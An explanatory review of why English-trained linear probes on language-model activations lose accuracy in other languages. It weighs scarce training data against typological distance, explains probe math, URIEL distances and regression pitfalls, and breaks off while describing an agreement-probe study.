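# Why English-trained probes fail in other languages: scarce training data or linguistic distance

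## What is being explained: probes, transfer loss, data share and linguistic distance

A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model to predict some property of the text or of the model's answer, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether an answer contains a factual error. Most work on probes has used English text. A probe trained on English often does worse on other languages, and researchers have two main explanations. The model may have been trained on too little text in the other language, or that language may differ too much from English in script, word order and morphology (the way it builds word forms).

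### How a linear probe works

Fitting a probe requires labelled examples. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used 50,000 English sentences from newspapers and books as grammatical examples. They made ungrammatical counterparts by inserting random tokens, deleting tokens or shuffling five consecutive tokens. They then ran every sentence through the model and kept the activation vector h at the last token, usually the closing punctuation mark, because the model has processed the whole sentence by then.

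A logistic probe has one weight for each number in h, collected in a vector w, plus a constant b. It turns the activations into a probability that the sentence is grammatical:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training picks the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + α‖w‖²

The label yᵢ is 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 for an ungrammatical one. The sum grows when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The last term keeps the weights small so the probe does not memorise its training sentences. Researchers choose α on held-out data. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations and b sets a threshold along it. The probe labels a sentence grammatical when w·h + b is above zero.

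Probes vary in complexity. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) uses a simple one, the mass-mean probe, which needs no optimisation. Its direction is the average activation of the grammatical sentences minus the average activation of the ungrammatical ones. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a more complex probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, to detect factual errors. Unlike a linear probe, this network can learn a curved boundary.

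To apply an English probe to Swedish, one runs Swedish sentences through the same model, takes the activations at the same layer and token position, and computes w·h + b with the w and b learned from English labels alone. The probe may fail because the direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in English doesn't separate them in Swedish. It may also fail because the threshold is wrong, even if the direction is right. If every Swedish activation differs from its English counterpart by the same vector c, every score shifts by w·c, and the probe may classify nearly all sentences as grammatical while still ranking them correctly.

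That second failure lowers plain accuracy but not the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so it depends only on the ranking. AUC also helps when the balance between the two classes varies across languages. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tests probes on Hindi, English and a mixture of the two, and all three of its models make up facts far more often in Hindi and the mixture than in English. If nine answers in ten are wrong, a probe that always answers "wrong" has 90% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5, which is chance. However, AUC is unstable when one class has only a handful of examples.

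### Three accuracies and two differences

Measuring how much accuracy an English probe loses in a language L requires three numbers: its accuracy on English, its accuracy on L, and the accuracy on L of a probe trained on L, called the within-language accuracy.

- Total drop = English probe on English − English probe on L
- Transfer loss = within-language accuracy on L − English probe on L

Suppose an English-trained probe scores 90 on English and 60 on L, while a probe trained on L scores 80 on L. The total drop is 90 − 60 = 30 points. Of these, 90 − 80 = 10 points remain even with the probe trained on L, so the model seems to encode the property more weakly in L than in English. The other 80 − 60 = 20 points are transfer loss, because the information is in L's activations but the English probe misses it. Readers could not tell from the 90 and the 60 alone whether the model encodes the property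 weakly in L or in a different direction from English.

Transfer loss is misleading when both probes are guessing. With two equally common classes, guessing scores 50, so if L's own probe and the English probe both score 50, the loss is zero even though nothing has transferred. Rahbar (2026) makes this point about grammaticality probes in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, arguing that transfer accuracy is meaningful only where the language's own probe works. Some studies use a ratio instead of the difference, and it has the same problem. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) divides the cross-lingual score by the target language's own score, which gives 60/80, or 0.75, in the invented case above. Two probes that both guess would get a ratio of 1, the same as perfect transfer. This is less of a problem in that paper because its probes must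 retrieve the right item from many, so guessing scores close to zero.

Within-language accuracy also depends on the quality and amount of data. A probe with few training examples scores low for reasons unrelated to the model, and the English probe may beat it, which makes the transfer loss negative. Rahbar guards against this by capping each language at 300 sentence pairs and training on 60% of them, which gives sixteen of the study's seventeen languages 180 training examples each. Translation is another source of error. *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) fits separate probes for sixteen languages on English datasets translated with Google Translate. Bad translations lower a probe's score, and the lower score looks like weaker encoding. Datta and colleagues also translated their questions, and they checked 600 of them by hand and found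 about nine in ten correct.

### Why either cause could produce either part

Scarce data and linguistic distance could each plausibly cause both the weaker encoding and the transfer loss.

A model trained on little Bashkir text may never have learnt which verb forms go with which subjects. In that case scarcity has caused weak encoding, and no probe can find the distinction. Scarcity could also leave a model with a usable distinction that is not aligned with the English one, since predicting text does not require two languages to share a direction. Languages may come to share one because it saves capacity or because they appear in the same documents, but both pressures are weaker for a language that makes up a tiny part of the training text.

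Linguistic distance is the more obvious explanation for transfer loss. If a language marks agreement with suffixes on a verb at the end of the clause, the model may need computations that it does not need for English, and the result may lie along a different direction. Distance can also weaken the encoding. A model can reuse less of what it learnt from English when it processes a dissimilar language than a similar one, so a million sentences in the dissimilar language may teach it less. Tokenizers add to this problem. Tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is often high for languages that were rare in the tokenizer's own training data and for languages with long, heavily inflected words, so the model has to assemble each word from more pieces.

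So distinguishing weaker encoding from transfer loss shows which quantity a study measured, and therefore which of these routes its result is evidence about, but it does not by itself identify a cause.

### Measuring data share

Data share is the fraction of a model's pretraining text that is in a given language. It varies by model as well as by language, so Russian may make up a large part of one model's pretraining text and almost none of another's. Wang and colleagues, for example, left the OLMo models out of their tests in languages other than English because those models have limited multilingual ability.

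The best measure of a language's data share is a table of token counts by language from the model's developer. The developers of some open multilingual models have published such tables. Developers of leading commercial models generally have not, and even open-weight releases often lack one. Researchers studying those models have to estimate the share from public information, which in practice means the amount of text on the web in that language.

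Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages used to build many training sets, publishes language statistics for its crawls, and Wikipedia publishes article counts for each edition. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), a study of how writing systems fare in digital infrastructure, combines article counts with the number of bytes in CC-100, a multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl. The choice of unit affects how languages compare. Article counts give a one-line stub written by a bot the same weight as a long essay. Byte counts inflate some scripts, since a Devanagari character takes three bytes in UTF-8 and a plain Latin letter takes one. Token counts inflate languages with high fertility, meaning more tokens per word.

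Coarser still are resource classes. Joshi and colleagues proposed a widely used scale in 2020, running from 0 for the least resourced languages to 5 for the most. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, sets the classes of seven languages beside their numbers of native speakers, and the two diverge:

| Language | Native speakers | Resource class |
|---|---|---|
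| English | 380 million | 5 |
| Polish | 40 million | 4 |
| Thai | 20.7 million | 3 |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 3 |
| Yoruba | 47 million | 2 |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 1 |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 1 |

Speaker numbers are therefore a poor proxy for the amount of text. The classes are imperfect too, because they also reflect how many labelled datasets exist for a language, and a language model may not have been trained on any of those datasets. Li and colleagues use only two groups, high-resource and low-resource, based on the volume of digital content and linguistic resources. This split cannot show whether ten times more text brings a small or large gain.

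All these proxies describe the web, but before training, developers filter web text, remove duplicates, and often repeat text from small languages to raise their share. A proxy may therefore rank languages roughly correctly and still be far off for any one of them. Share may also be the wrong quantity to measure. A language that makes up 1% of a 100-billion-token corpus has 1 billion tokens, while the same language at 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus has 10 billion, and it is not obvious which model should handle the language better.

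### Turning grammar into a distance

Most studies measure typological distance, or how much two languages differ in structure, using URIEL, a database of language features, and lang2vec, the tool that looks up its vectors and distances. *URIEL and lang2vec* (Littell, Mortensen and colleagues, 2017) took the grammatical features from existing sources, mainly the World Atlas of Language Structures, and recoded them as yes-or-no values. The syntax vector has 103 such values. English and Kazakh both have a 1 for "subject before verb", but for "adposition before noun" English has a 1 (as in "in the house") and Kazakh has a 0, because its adpositions follow the noun.

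Two vectors u and v then give a cosine distance:

D(u, v) = 1 − (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two made-up languages can be compared on five features. Language A puts the object after the verb and uses prepositions; language B puts the object before the verb and uses postpositions. Both put the subject before the verb. Each language's vector has three 1s, and the only 1 they share is for subject before verb, so the distance is 1 − 1/(√3 × √3) = 0.67. The table also shows B with some of its values missing from the database.

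| Vector | Subject before verb | Object after verb | Adposition before noun | Object before verb | Adposition after noun | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, complete | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B, last two values missing, set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| B, all values missing, set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |

The less anyone has recorded about B, the closer it appears to A, even though B has not changed. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024) inferred the two filling rules in the table when they tried to reproduce URIEL's precomputed distances in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*. The documentation was also ambiguous about the formula. They could match 93% of the syntactic distances with an angular distance, which is the angle between the two vectors scaled to run from 0 to 1, but only 24% with the cosine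 distance above. *Modality Matching Matters* (2025) objects that the angular measure is ill-suited to such varied data.

Toossi and colleagues found that 43% of URIEL's 4,005 languages had no syntactic values, and 31% had no typological values of any kind. URIEL still gave distances for these languages.

The usual remedy is imputation, or predicting the missing values. Littell and colleagues predict each one by a vote among the ten nearest languages, measured by ancestry, geography and known features. They had no syntactic values for Slovak, for example. Czech is a sensible guide to it, but Hungarian is not, although it is also spoken in a neighbouring country. They report 93% accuracy when they hide known values and predict them. That test can only use recorded values, so it provides the least evidence about languages with the most values missing. A distance based on values filled in from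 relatives and neighbours is also partly a measure of family and geography.

*URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the database with five more sources and let users choose how to fill in missing values. The old version put Croatian and Serbian at a syntactic distance of 0.71, further apart than English and French at 0.46. The new version puts the two pairs at 0.00 and 0.45. Even after the merger, 87% of all values were missing, and the paper's best imputation method failed to find 27% of the features that were present. *Less is More* (2025) also describes missing values as prevalent in typological databases. Poorly described languages often also have little text, so the error in the distance is likely to vary with data share, which complicates any regression that includes both distance and data share.

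### What script and morphology add

Syntactic distance does not account for writing systems. The PyPI page for *lang2vec* lists feature sets for syntax, phonology, sound inventory, language family and geography, but none for script, and URIEL+ has none either. Ivanova notes that Tajik and Farsi are largely mutually intelligible. They are also close in grammar, but Tajik uses Cyrillic and Farsi uses the Arabic script, so the text a model reads in the two languages has almost no characters in common.

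Script largely determines lexical overlap, the proportion of words or word pieces that two languages' vocabularies share. *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and Haddadan, 2023) treats overlap as a separate factor from linguistic similarity. A shared script lets names, loanwords and numerals appear as the same tokens in both languages, and the model may align the rest of the two languages around these tokens.

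The original URIEL also has no morphological category, though a few of its syntactic features record whether a language expresses something, such as negation, with an affix. Khan and colleagues added 133 morphological features. Turkish expresses "from our houses" in one word, *evlerimizden*, where English uses three. Two languages with identical word order can differ greatly in how much they express in a single word, which affects how many tokens a word takes and where in the sentence the information a probe needs appears.

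### The two hypotheses

Under the pure data hypothesis, the English probe fails on a language because the model was trained on too little text in that language, and distance from English makes no difference among languages with equal data. Under the pure distance hypothesis, the probe fails because the language is too far from English, and the amount of data makes no difference among languages equally far away. Few researchers would defend either hypothesis without qualification, but the pure forms make it clear which languages can help distinguish the two.

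| Kind of language | Example | Data hypothesis | Distance hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful and close to English | Dutch | small loss | small loss |
| Scarce and far from English | Bashkir | large loss | large loss |
| Scarce and close to English | West Frisian | large loss | small loss |
| Plentiful and far from English | Japanese | small loss | large loss |

Dutch is close to English and has plentiful training data, while Bashkir is distant and has little. Adding more languages like these to a study therefore cannot separate the effect of data from that of distance. Including languages like West Frisian, which is close but has little data, and Japanese, which is distant but has plenty, can separate them in principle. In practice, "plentiful" is relative, since even Japanese has a far smaller share of the data than English in most models, and "close" depends on whether one counts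 script.

Both causes may also matter. Perhaps distance does harm only when data are scarce, because a model trained on enough Japanese text learns to align it with English. The loss would then be small for West Frisian and Japanese, and large only for languages like Bashkir. If instead either cause were enough on its own, both West Frisian and Japanese would show a large loss. A study that tests only languages like West Frisian, or only languages like Japanese, could mistake either pattern for evidence that only one cause matters.

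## Why regressions struggle to separate the two causes

An analyst with results for many languages can try to weigh the two hypotheses in one regression:

transfer loss = β₀ + β₁ · scarcity + β₂ · distance + error

Scarcity here is minus the logarithm of data share, so each halving of a language's share raises scarcity by the same amount. Rescaling all three variables to a standard deviation of 1 makes the coefficients comparable. For example, β₁ = 0.6 then means that one standard deviation more scarcity goes with 0.6 standard deviations more transfer loss. Under the pure data hypothesis, β₁ is positive and β₂ is zero. Under the pure distance hypothesis, β₁ is zero and β₂ is positive. In practice the estimates rarely separate the two causes, for reasons that include too few languages and a question the equation leaves out.

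### Two predictors that move together

A regression estimates the effect of scarcity by comparing languages that are equally far from English but have different amounts of text, and few such languages exist. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025), in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, tested multilingual models on word meanings in 28 languages and found that syntactic similarity was "highly correlated" with the amount of pretraining text.

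A correlation of r between two predictors multiplies the variance of each estimated coefficient by the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − r²). At r = 0.7 the factor is 1 / (1 − 0.49) = 1.96, so the standard error is √1.96 = 1.4 times as large as it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. The analyst would need about twice as many languages to get the same precision. At r = 0.9 the standard error is 2.3 times as large.

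The correlation between the two causes would hardly matter with thousands of observations, but studies of probes often have around 15 languages. Suppose both causes matter equally and together explain half the variance in transfer loss. If their correlation is r = 0.7, each standardised coefficient is about 0.38, with a standard error of √(0.5/12) × 1.4 = 0.29. The 12 is 15 languages minus three estimated coefficients, and the 1.4 is the increase due to the correlation. The 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 1.0. A test of the two coefficients together gives p = 0.016, but neither is significant by itself (p around 0.2), so the analyst can conclude that at least one of the causes predicts the loss but can say almost nothing about which.

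Splitting linguistic distance into its parts makes the two causes even harder to separate. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) compared lang2vec distance with overlap in tokens, cognates and features from Grambank, another grammatical database. They found that every pair of measures correlated significantly, and they had too little data to fit a regression on the separate features.

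### Noise in the measure of scarcity

Measurement error makes estimates wrong on average, whereas collinearity only makes them imprecise. Suppose that scarcity has a true coefficient of 0.6, distance has no effect, and true scarcity and distance correlate at 0.7. The analyst doesn't know the true data shares and uses a proxy with a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half the proxy's variance reflects true scarcity and half is random noise. The proxy then correlates with true scarcity at √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

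Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, set out the correlations that follow in such a case. Each is a product of the links along the path between two variables:

- proxy and distance: 0.71 × 0.7 = 0.495
- proxy and transfer loss: 0.71 × 0.6 = 0.424
- distance and transfer loss: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

The last correlation exists only because distant languages tend to be scarce. With two predictors, the standardised coefficient of one is its correlation with the outcome, minus the part that runs through the other predictor, divided by 1 minus the squared correlation between the two:

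scarcity: (0.424 − 0.42 × 0.495) / (1 − 0.495²) = 0.216 / 0.755 = 0.29

distance: (0.42 − 0.424 × 0.495) / (1 − 0.495²) = 0.210 / 0.755 = 0.28

The regression estimates the effect of scarcity at half its true size and gives distance, which has no real effect, a coefficient of almost the same size. With transfer accuracy as the outcome instead of loss, the true coefficient of −0.6 for scarcity is estimated as −0.29, and distance gets −0.28. This happens because distance helps predict the part of true scarcity that the proxy misses. The usual check, the variance inflation factor, would not reveal the problem. The proxy and distance correlate at only 0.495, so the factor is 1.3, which looks harmless.

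The same formulas give the result for other reliabilities:

| Reliability of the scarcity measure | Estimated effect of scarcity (true: 0.60) | Estimated effect of distance (true: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The bottom row is plausible. *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?* (2024) compares the six-step resource scale of Joshi and colleagues with each language's share of the pretraining data for five models. The correlation was highest for mBERT, an early multilingual model, at 0.52, and lowest for GPT-3, at 0.18. If the scale were true scarcity plus random noise, a correlation of 0.52 would mean a reliability of 0.52² = 0.27. The true reliability could be higher, because part of the mismatch may come from comparing six coarse steps with a percentage. Even so, a study that uses resource classes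 as its only control for data probably accounts for little of the difference in data between languages.

Adding languages does not help separate the two causes, because when predictors are measured with error, a larger sample estimates the wrong coefficient more precisely. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which heat drives both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. They controlled for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, instead of the thermometer reading. In 92% of 10,000 runs, ice cream sales still "predicted" deaths. They also calculated that, with both predictors at a reliability of 0.4, a test at the 5% level would find such a false effect 12% of the time with 30 observations and strong correlations (0.6), and 76% of the time with 30,000 observations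 and weak correlations (0.2).

Westfall and Yarkoni also found that moderate reliability produced more false positives than very low reliability. Zoh and colleagues traced this to the assumption that both predictors are equally noisy. When only the control is noisy, the spurious association grows steadily as its reliability falls, as in the table.

Measures of linguistic distance are noisy too, because many of the typological values behind them are missing or imputed. If distance were the only true cause and were measured with a reliability of 0.5, while scarcity were known exactly, the two estimates would swap, to 0.29 for distance and 0.28 for scarcity. Two nearly equal coefficients are therefore consistent with scarcity being the only cause, distance being the only cause, or both being causes.

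Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for the reliability of each measure. In the example, an analyst who knew that the reliability was 0.5 could divide the proxy's two correlations by 0.71, recover 0.7 and 0.6, and get a distance coefficient of zero. Nobody knows the reliability of a web-based proxy for data share that precisely. But a researcher can still report how low the reliability would have to be for the distance effect to disappear, and readers can judge whether that is plausible.

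All of this assumes random noise, but some of the error depends on the language's structure. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, found that models predict text less well in agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which string many suffixes together, than in fusional ones such as English. The gap shrank most when they equalised the training sets after correcting for the "byte premium", the extra bytes a language needs to express the same content. They concluded that the gap came from dataset size rather than morphology. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) disputes this, because the experiments Arnett and Bergen compared also differed in vocabulary size, training text and choice of languages. It adds that counts of characters, words and tokens all depend on morphology or on the tokenizer.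 If so, no simple count measures the amount of text independently of the language's structure, and a regression that uses such a count includes some linguistic distance in its data variable.

### Counting languages instead of pairs

Researchers with few languages often enlarge the sample by training a probe on each language and testing it on all the others. Seventeen languages give 17 × 16 = 272 ordered pairs, but each language appears in 32 of them, so the results are not independent. If the Turkish test sentences are unusually hard, for example, scores fall in all 16 pairs that test on Turkish.

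One of Rahbar's analyses shows how much this can matter. He took the direction that a grammaticality probe had learned in one language and added it to the model's activations while the model processed another language, an intervention known as steering. The benefit seemed to shrink with linguistic distance (r = −0.22). Treating the 272 language pairs as independent gave p = 0.0006, but using the seventeen languages as the unit of analysis gave p = 0.155, which is no evidence of a trend.

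The second figure comes from a language-level permutation test, which statisticians call a Mantel test. It works on two square tables with a row and a column for each language, one holding the results and the other the distances:

1. Compute the correlation between the two tables over all pairs of different languages.
2. Shuffle the names of the languages in one table, so that Turkish's entire row and column move together to, say, Catalan's place.
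3. Compute the correlation again, and repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

The permutation test moves whole rows and columns together, so the shuffled tables keep the same dependence between language pairs as the real one. But the test can establish little with only a few languages. Three languages have only six orderings, so the p-value can never fall below 1/6.

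The permutation test treats all languages as interchangeable, but Hindi and Urdu are almost a single observation, and the same is true to a lesser degree of the Romance languages. Rahbar suggests taking language families into account when shuffling. Relatedness between languages also matters in a study that tests only English probes, even though each target language appears once and the problem of overlapping pairs does not arise.

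A mixed-effects model is the other common remedy. It adds a term for each source language i and each target language j:

transfer(i, j) = β₀ + β₁ · distance(i, j) + uᵢ + vⱼ + error(i, j)

The term uᵢ represents how well probes from language i transfer in general, and vⱼ represents how easy language j is as a target. The regression treats both as random draws from a common distribution, which leaves more of the data for estimating the other effects. Boguraev and colleagues fitted such a regression to fifteen languages, with a further random term for each of their four language models. They planned to let the effect of distance differ between languages as well, but the regression did not converge until they removed those terms. Their final version therefore assumes one slope for all languages, and its p-values will be too small if the slopes differ.

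Repeated measurements on the same languages also make a sample look larger than it is. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, used language models' activations to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. With only three languages, their mixed-effects model had about one degree of freedom for the effect of typological distance. They acknowledge this, add a second interval computed by resampling whole languages, and describe the distance effect as a pattern to test on at least ten languages.

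### Dropping weak languages narrows the range

A transfer result means little when the language's own probe is guessing, so it seems sensible to leave such languages out. But they are often the most distant ones, and a correlation depends on how widely the predictor varies. If transfer falls along a straight line with constant scatter around it, then cutting the spread of distances to a fraction k of its original size turns a correlation r into

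r′ = r·k / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Rahbar's correlation between distance and probe transfer weakened from −0.66 to −0.47 when he excluded four languages. One possible explanation is that the failed probes had inflated the trend. Another is that excluding these languages narrowed the range of distances, since they rank first, third, fourth and fifth of the seventeen in average distance from the others. The standard formula for range restriction gives the same change in correlation if the spread of distances shrinks to about 60% of what it was.

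He tried to separate the explanations by checking all 2,380 ways of dropping four languages. Only three other sets narrowed the range as much, and dropping each gave correlations of −0.33, −0.46 and −0.48, so narrowing the range can by itself produce a fall in correlation of that size. Three comparisons were too few to tell how much of the fall came from narrowing, and he does not claim that half the trend was an artefact.

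Slopes are safer to compare than correlations here because, under the same assumptions, removing distant languages makes the slope less certain but doesn't shrink it. Standardised coefficients have the same weakness as correlations, which distorts comparisons between the two causes. In a sample of European languages, data share can vary a thousandfold while distance from English hardly varies, so data will seem to matter more. Distance will seem to matter more in a sample of well-resourced languages from several continents.

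### Controlling for fertility

Controlling for tokenizer fertility, which is easy to compute and predicts poor performance, may hide some of the effect of data scarcity. A language that is scarce in the model's training text is usually scarce in the tokenizer's too, so scarcity may increase transfer loss by raising fertility, which would make fertility a mediator.

Suppose one standard deviation of data scarcity raises tokenizer fertility by 0.5, one standard deviation of fertility raises transfer loss by 0.6, and scarcity also raises transfer loss directly by 0.3. The total effect of scarcity is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, but a regression that controls for fertility estimates only the direct effect, 0.3. If scarcity affected transfer only through fertility, the estimate would be zero, and the analyst might conclude that data do not matter. Controlling for fertility can also hide an effect of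 linguistic distance, because rich morphology, one way a language can differ from English, raises fertility too.

Guo and colleagues found that the layer whose activations best predicted brain scans was 1.8 layers later for Chinese than for English. Controlling for fertility, the average number of tokens per word, removed about 60% of that shift. With the tokenizer of XLM-R, a multilingual model, fertility is 2.4 for Chinese and 1.4 for English. They call the 60% an upper bound because fertility is hard to separate from how much information each word carries. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not make the shift an artefact, since fertility may be part of how the difference between the languages comes about.

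The data cannot show whether fertility is a mediator or a confounder. Zoh and colleagues point out that both arrangements produce the same correlations and call for the same statistical test, so researchers have to decide based on how the system was built. When developers trained the tokenizer on a different mixture from the model, fertility varies partly independently of data share and is closer to a separate cause. Running the regression with and without fertility at least separates the total effect from the part that does not pass through the tokenizer.

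### Text in related languages

A language's own data share can badly understate how much relevant text the model has seen. A rough way to write its effective exposure is

exposure(L) = n(L) + Σ w(L, M) · n(M)

where n is the number of tokens in a language, the sum runs over all other languages M, and the weight w is between 0 and 1 and larger for similar languages. Suppose a model has 10 million tokens of West Frisian and 10 billion of Dutch. Even at a weight of 0.05, Dutch contributes the equivalent of 500 million tokens, fifty times what West Frisian has itself. Basque has no known living relatives, so 10 million tokens of Basque come with far less help. A regression on data share would treat the two as equally scarce. The languages with large, well-covered relatives are mostly European ones near English, so much of the difference would end up in the distance coefficient.

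*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that adding related languages improved low-resource languages in controlled studies, though it sometimes hurt high-resource ones. Goworek and Dubossarsky observed something similar in MuRIL, a model pretrained on English and 16 Indian languages. MuRIL had less Hindi than English text, yet it did best on Hindi after training on word-sense examples from other languages. They credit the related Indian languages, several of which share Hindi's script or some of its vocabulary. The comparison is loose because the Hindi test covers only 60 nouns, comes from a different dataset than the English data, and may be easier.

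### Distance from the dominant language

English is itself one of the languages in that sum, and in most models by far the largest, so languages close to it gain the most exposure. Distance from English would then matter because English dominates the data, and it would matter less in a model with a different mixture. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it needs a product term, where E is English's share of the model's pretraining text:

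transfer loss = β₀ + β₁ · scarcity + β₂ · distance + β₃ · (distance × E) + error

The slope on distance is now β₂ + β₃E. If β₂ = 0 and β₃ = 0.5, the slope is 0.45 in a model trained on 90% English text and 0.15 in one trained on 30%. A study of a single model cannot detect this variation, because E is the same for all its languages. A study of the first model would find a slope of 0.45, which would look like a constant effect of linguistic distance.

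Guo and colleagues included an interaction term that let the slope on distance depend on the type of model. They also found that the ranking of the languages reversed in a model trained mostly on Chinese. A fixed penalty for distance from English cannot explain that reversal.

Distance may also interact with scarcity. Suppose distance does harm only when text is scarce, so the transfer loss is 5 points for Dutch, West Frisian and Japanese but 25 for Bashkir, which is both distant from English and short of text. A regression with separate effects for scarcity and distance, fitted to these four languages, estimates each effect at 10 points. It predicts losses of 0, 10, 10 and 20, which are each off by 5 points. This misfit would be hard to notice in noisy results with few languages like West Frisian, which is close to English but short of text, or Japanese, which is distant but has plenty.

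### Designs that would separate the causes

One remedy is to choose languages so that scarcity and distance barely correlate. If r falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the variance inflation factor falls from 1.96 to 1.04, and the same number of languages gives almost twice the information about each effect. Such a sample would also contain the combinations of scarcity and distance needed to estimate their interaction. Rahbar similarly attributes the confounding in his own variables to sampling, and says that further analysis of the same languages cannot fix it.

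Testing each language in several models gets round most of the problem, because a language has the same grammar in all of them while its data share differs. The regression can then include a separate constant for each language:

transfer loss(L, m) = a(L) + c(m) + β · scarcity(L, m) + error

The constant a(L) absorbs whatever stays fixed about a language, including its distance from English and the difficulty of its test sentences, and c(m) does the same for each model. The coefficient β then depends on how scarcity varies between models for the same language. BLOOM's pretraining text, for instance, has more Arabic than XLM-R's and no German. This design needs published token counts and works best with models of similar size and architecture. If the models also have different dominant languages, it can test whether distance from English matters only in models trained mainly on English.

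Experiments can control for other differences between models. A researcher can pretrain several copies of one model with different amounts of a single language and train the same probes on each. A second experiment can hold the amount of text fixed and change the language, for example by replacing every letter of English with an invented symbol or by moving all verbs to the end of the clause. These artificial languages are less rich than real ones, but they let a researcher vary script and word order one at a time, which is impossible with any sample of natural languages.

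## Probes for grammar: transfer falls with linguistic distance, with reservations

Two studies from 2026 found that grammatical directions transfer less well between languages as linguistic distance grows. They build on earlier work with multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google trained on text in 104 languages. That work showed that probes for grammar can transfer between languages, and it found hints that both scarce training data and linguistic distance limit transfer.

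### Early probes of multilingual BERT

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained probes to recover dependency trees, which link each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "the old house fell", for example, "old" links to "house" and "house" links to "fell". Their probe is a matrix B, which training adjusts so that for every pair of words i and j

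‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

The score is the percentage of links that the probe recovers. Across eleven languages, a probe trained on the test language recovered 76.8% on average, and the best probe from any other language recovered 68.5%. Probes on a copy of mBERT with randomised layers recovered 52.9%. The gap between the first two figures varied a good deal by language:

| Test language | Own probe | Best probe from another language | Difference |
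|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79.4 | 75.8 | 3.6 |
| Latvian | 77.1 | 73.2 | 3.9 |
| Arabic | 72.8 | 68.6 | 4.2 |
| German | 83.4 | 70.8 | 12.6 |
| English | 80.1 | 65.4 | 14.7 |
| Chinese | 66.3 | 51.1 | 15.2 |

Neither hypothesis predicts this order. Latvian loses little despite having far less text online than German or English, while English loses 14.7 points even though it has the most text and its close relative German was among the possible sources. The comparison is rough, because the researchers picked the best source for each language after seeing the results, and a language with a high score of its own can lose more points. They also could not tell how much of the transfer came from shared word pieces, though some transfer remained between languages that share almost none.

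Chi and colleagues tested one component of linguistic distance separately, the order of adjectives and nouns. Probes trained on languages that put adjectives before nouns recovered 84% of the noun–adjective links in French when the adjective came first and 86% when it came second. Probes trained on languages with the opposite order recovered 87% and 88%. The difference in order does not seem to have hurt the probes' performance, even though it counts towards typological distance like any other feature.

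Papadimitriou, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Subjecthood*, found that one grammatical difference, how a language marks case, does affect probes. They trained small neural networks in 24 languages to tell subjects from objects in sentences that contain both. The networks averaged 82.6% accuracy on other languages, and English stood out neither as a source nor as a target. They then tested the networks on subjects of verbs without an object, as in "the lawyer laughed". Most languages treat this noun like any other subject, but Basque marks it like an object, and Hindi and Urdu do so in some sentences. Networks trained on any of these three languages were more likely to label such nouns as objects, even in other languages and even though their training sentences had contained none. The source language's case system had changed the boundary that the network learned, which is one way linguistic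 distance can cause transfer loss.

The first large study to report both causes examined neurons rather than transfer. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) searched for the neurons that encode 14 grammatical categories in 43 languages. They found that the overlap between languages depended on how close the languages were and how much pretraining text they had. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that languages share neurons for syntactic agreement in autoregressive models, which predict the next token. Both 2026 studies use models of this type.

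### Agreement probes in seventeen languages

Rahbar trained a linear probe for subject–verb agreement in each of seventeen languages. Each probe uses activations from the middle layer of XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model from Meta, taken at the verb that carries the agreement. The sentences come from *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a collection of minimal pairs, which are sentences identical except for one agreement error ("the keys are here" and "the keys is here").

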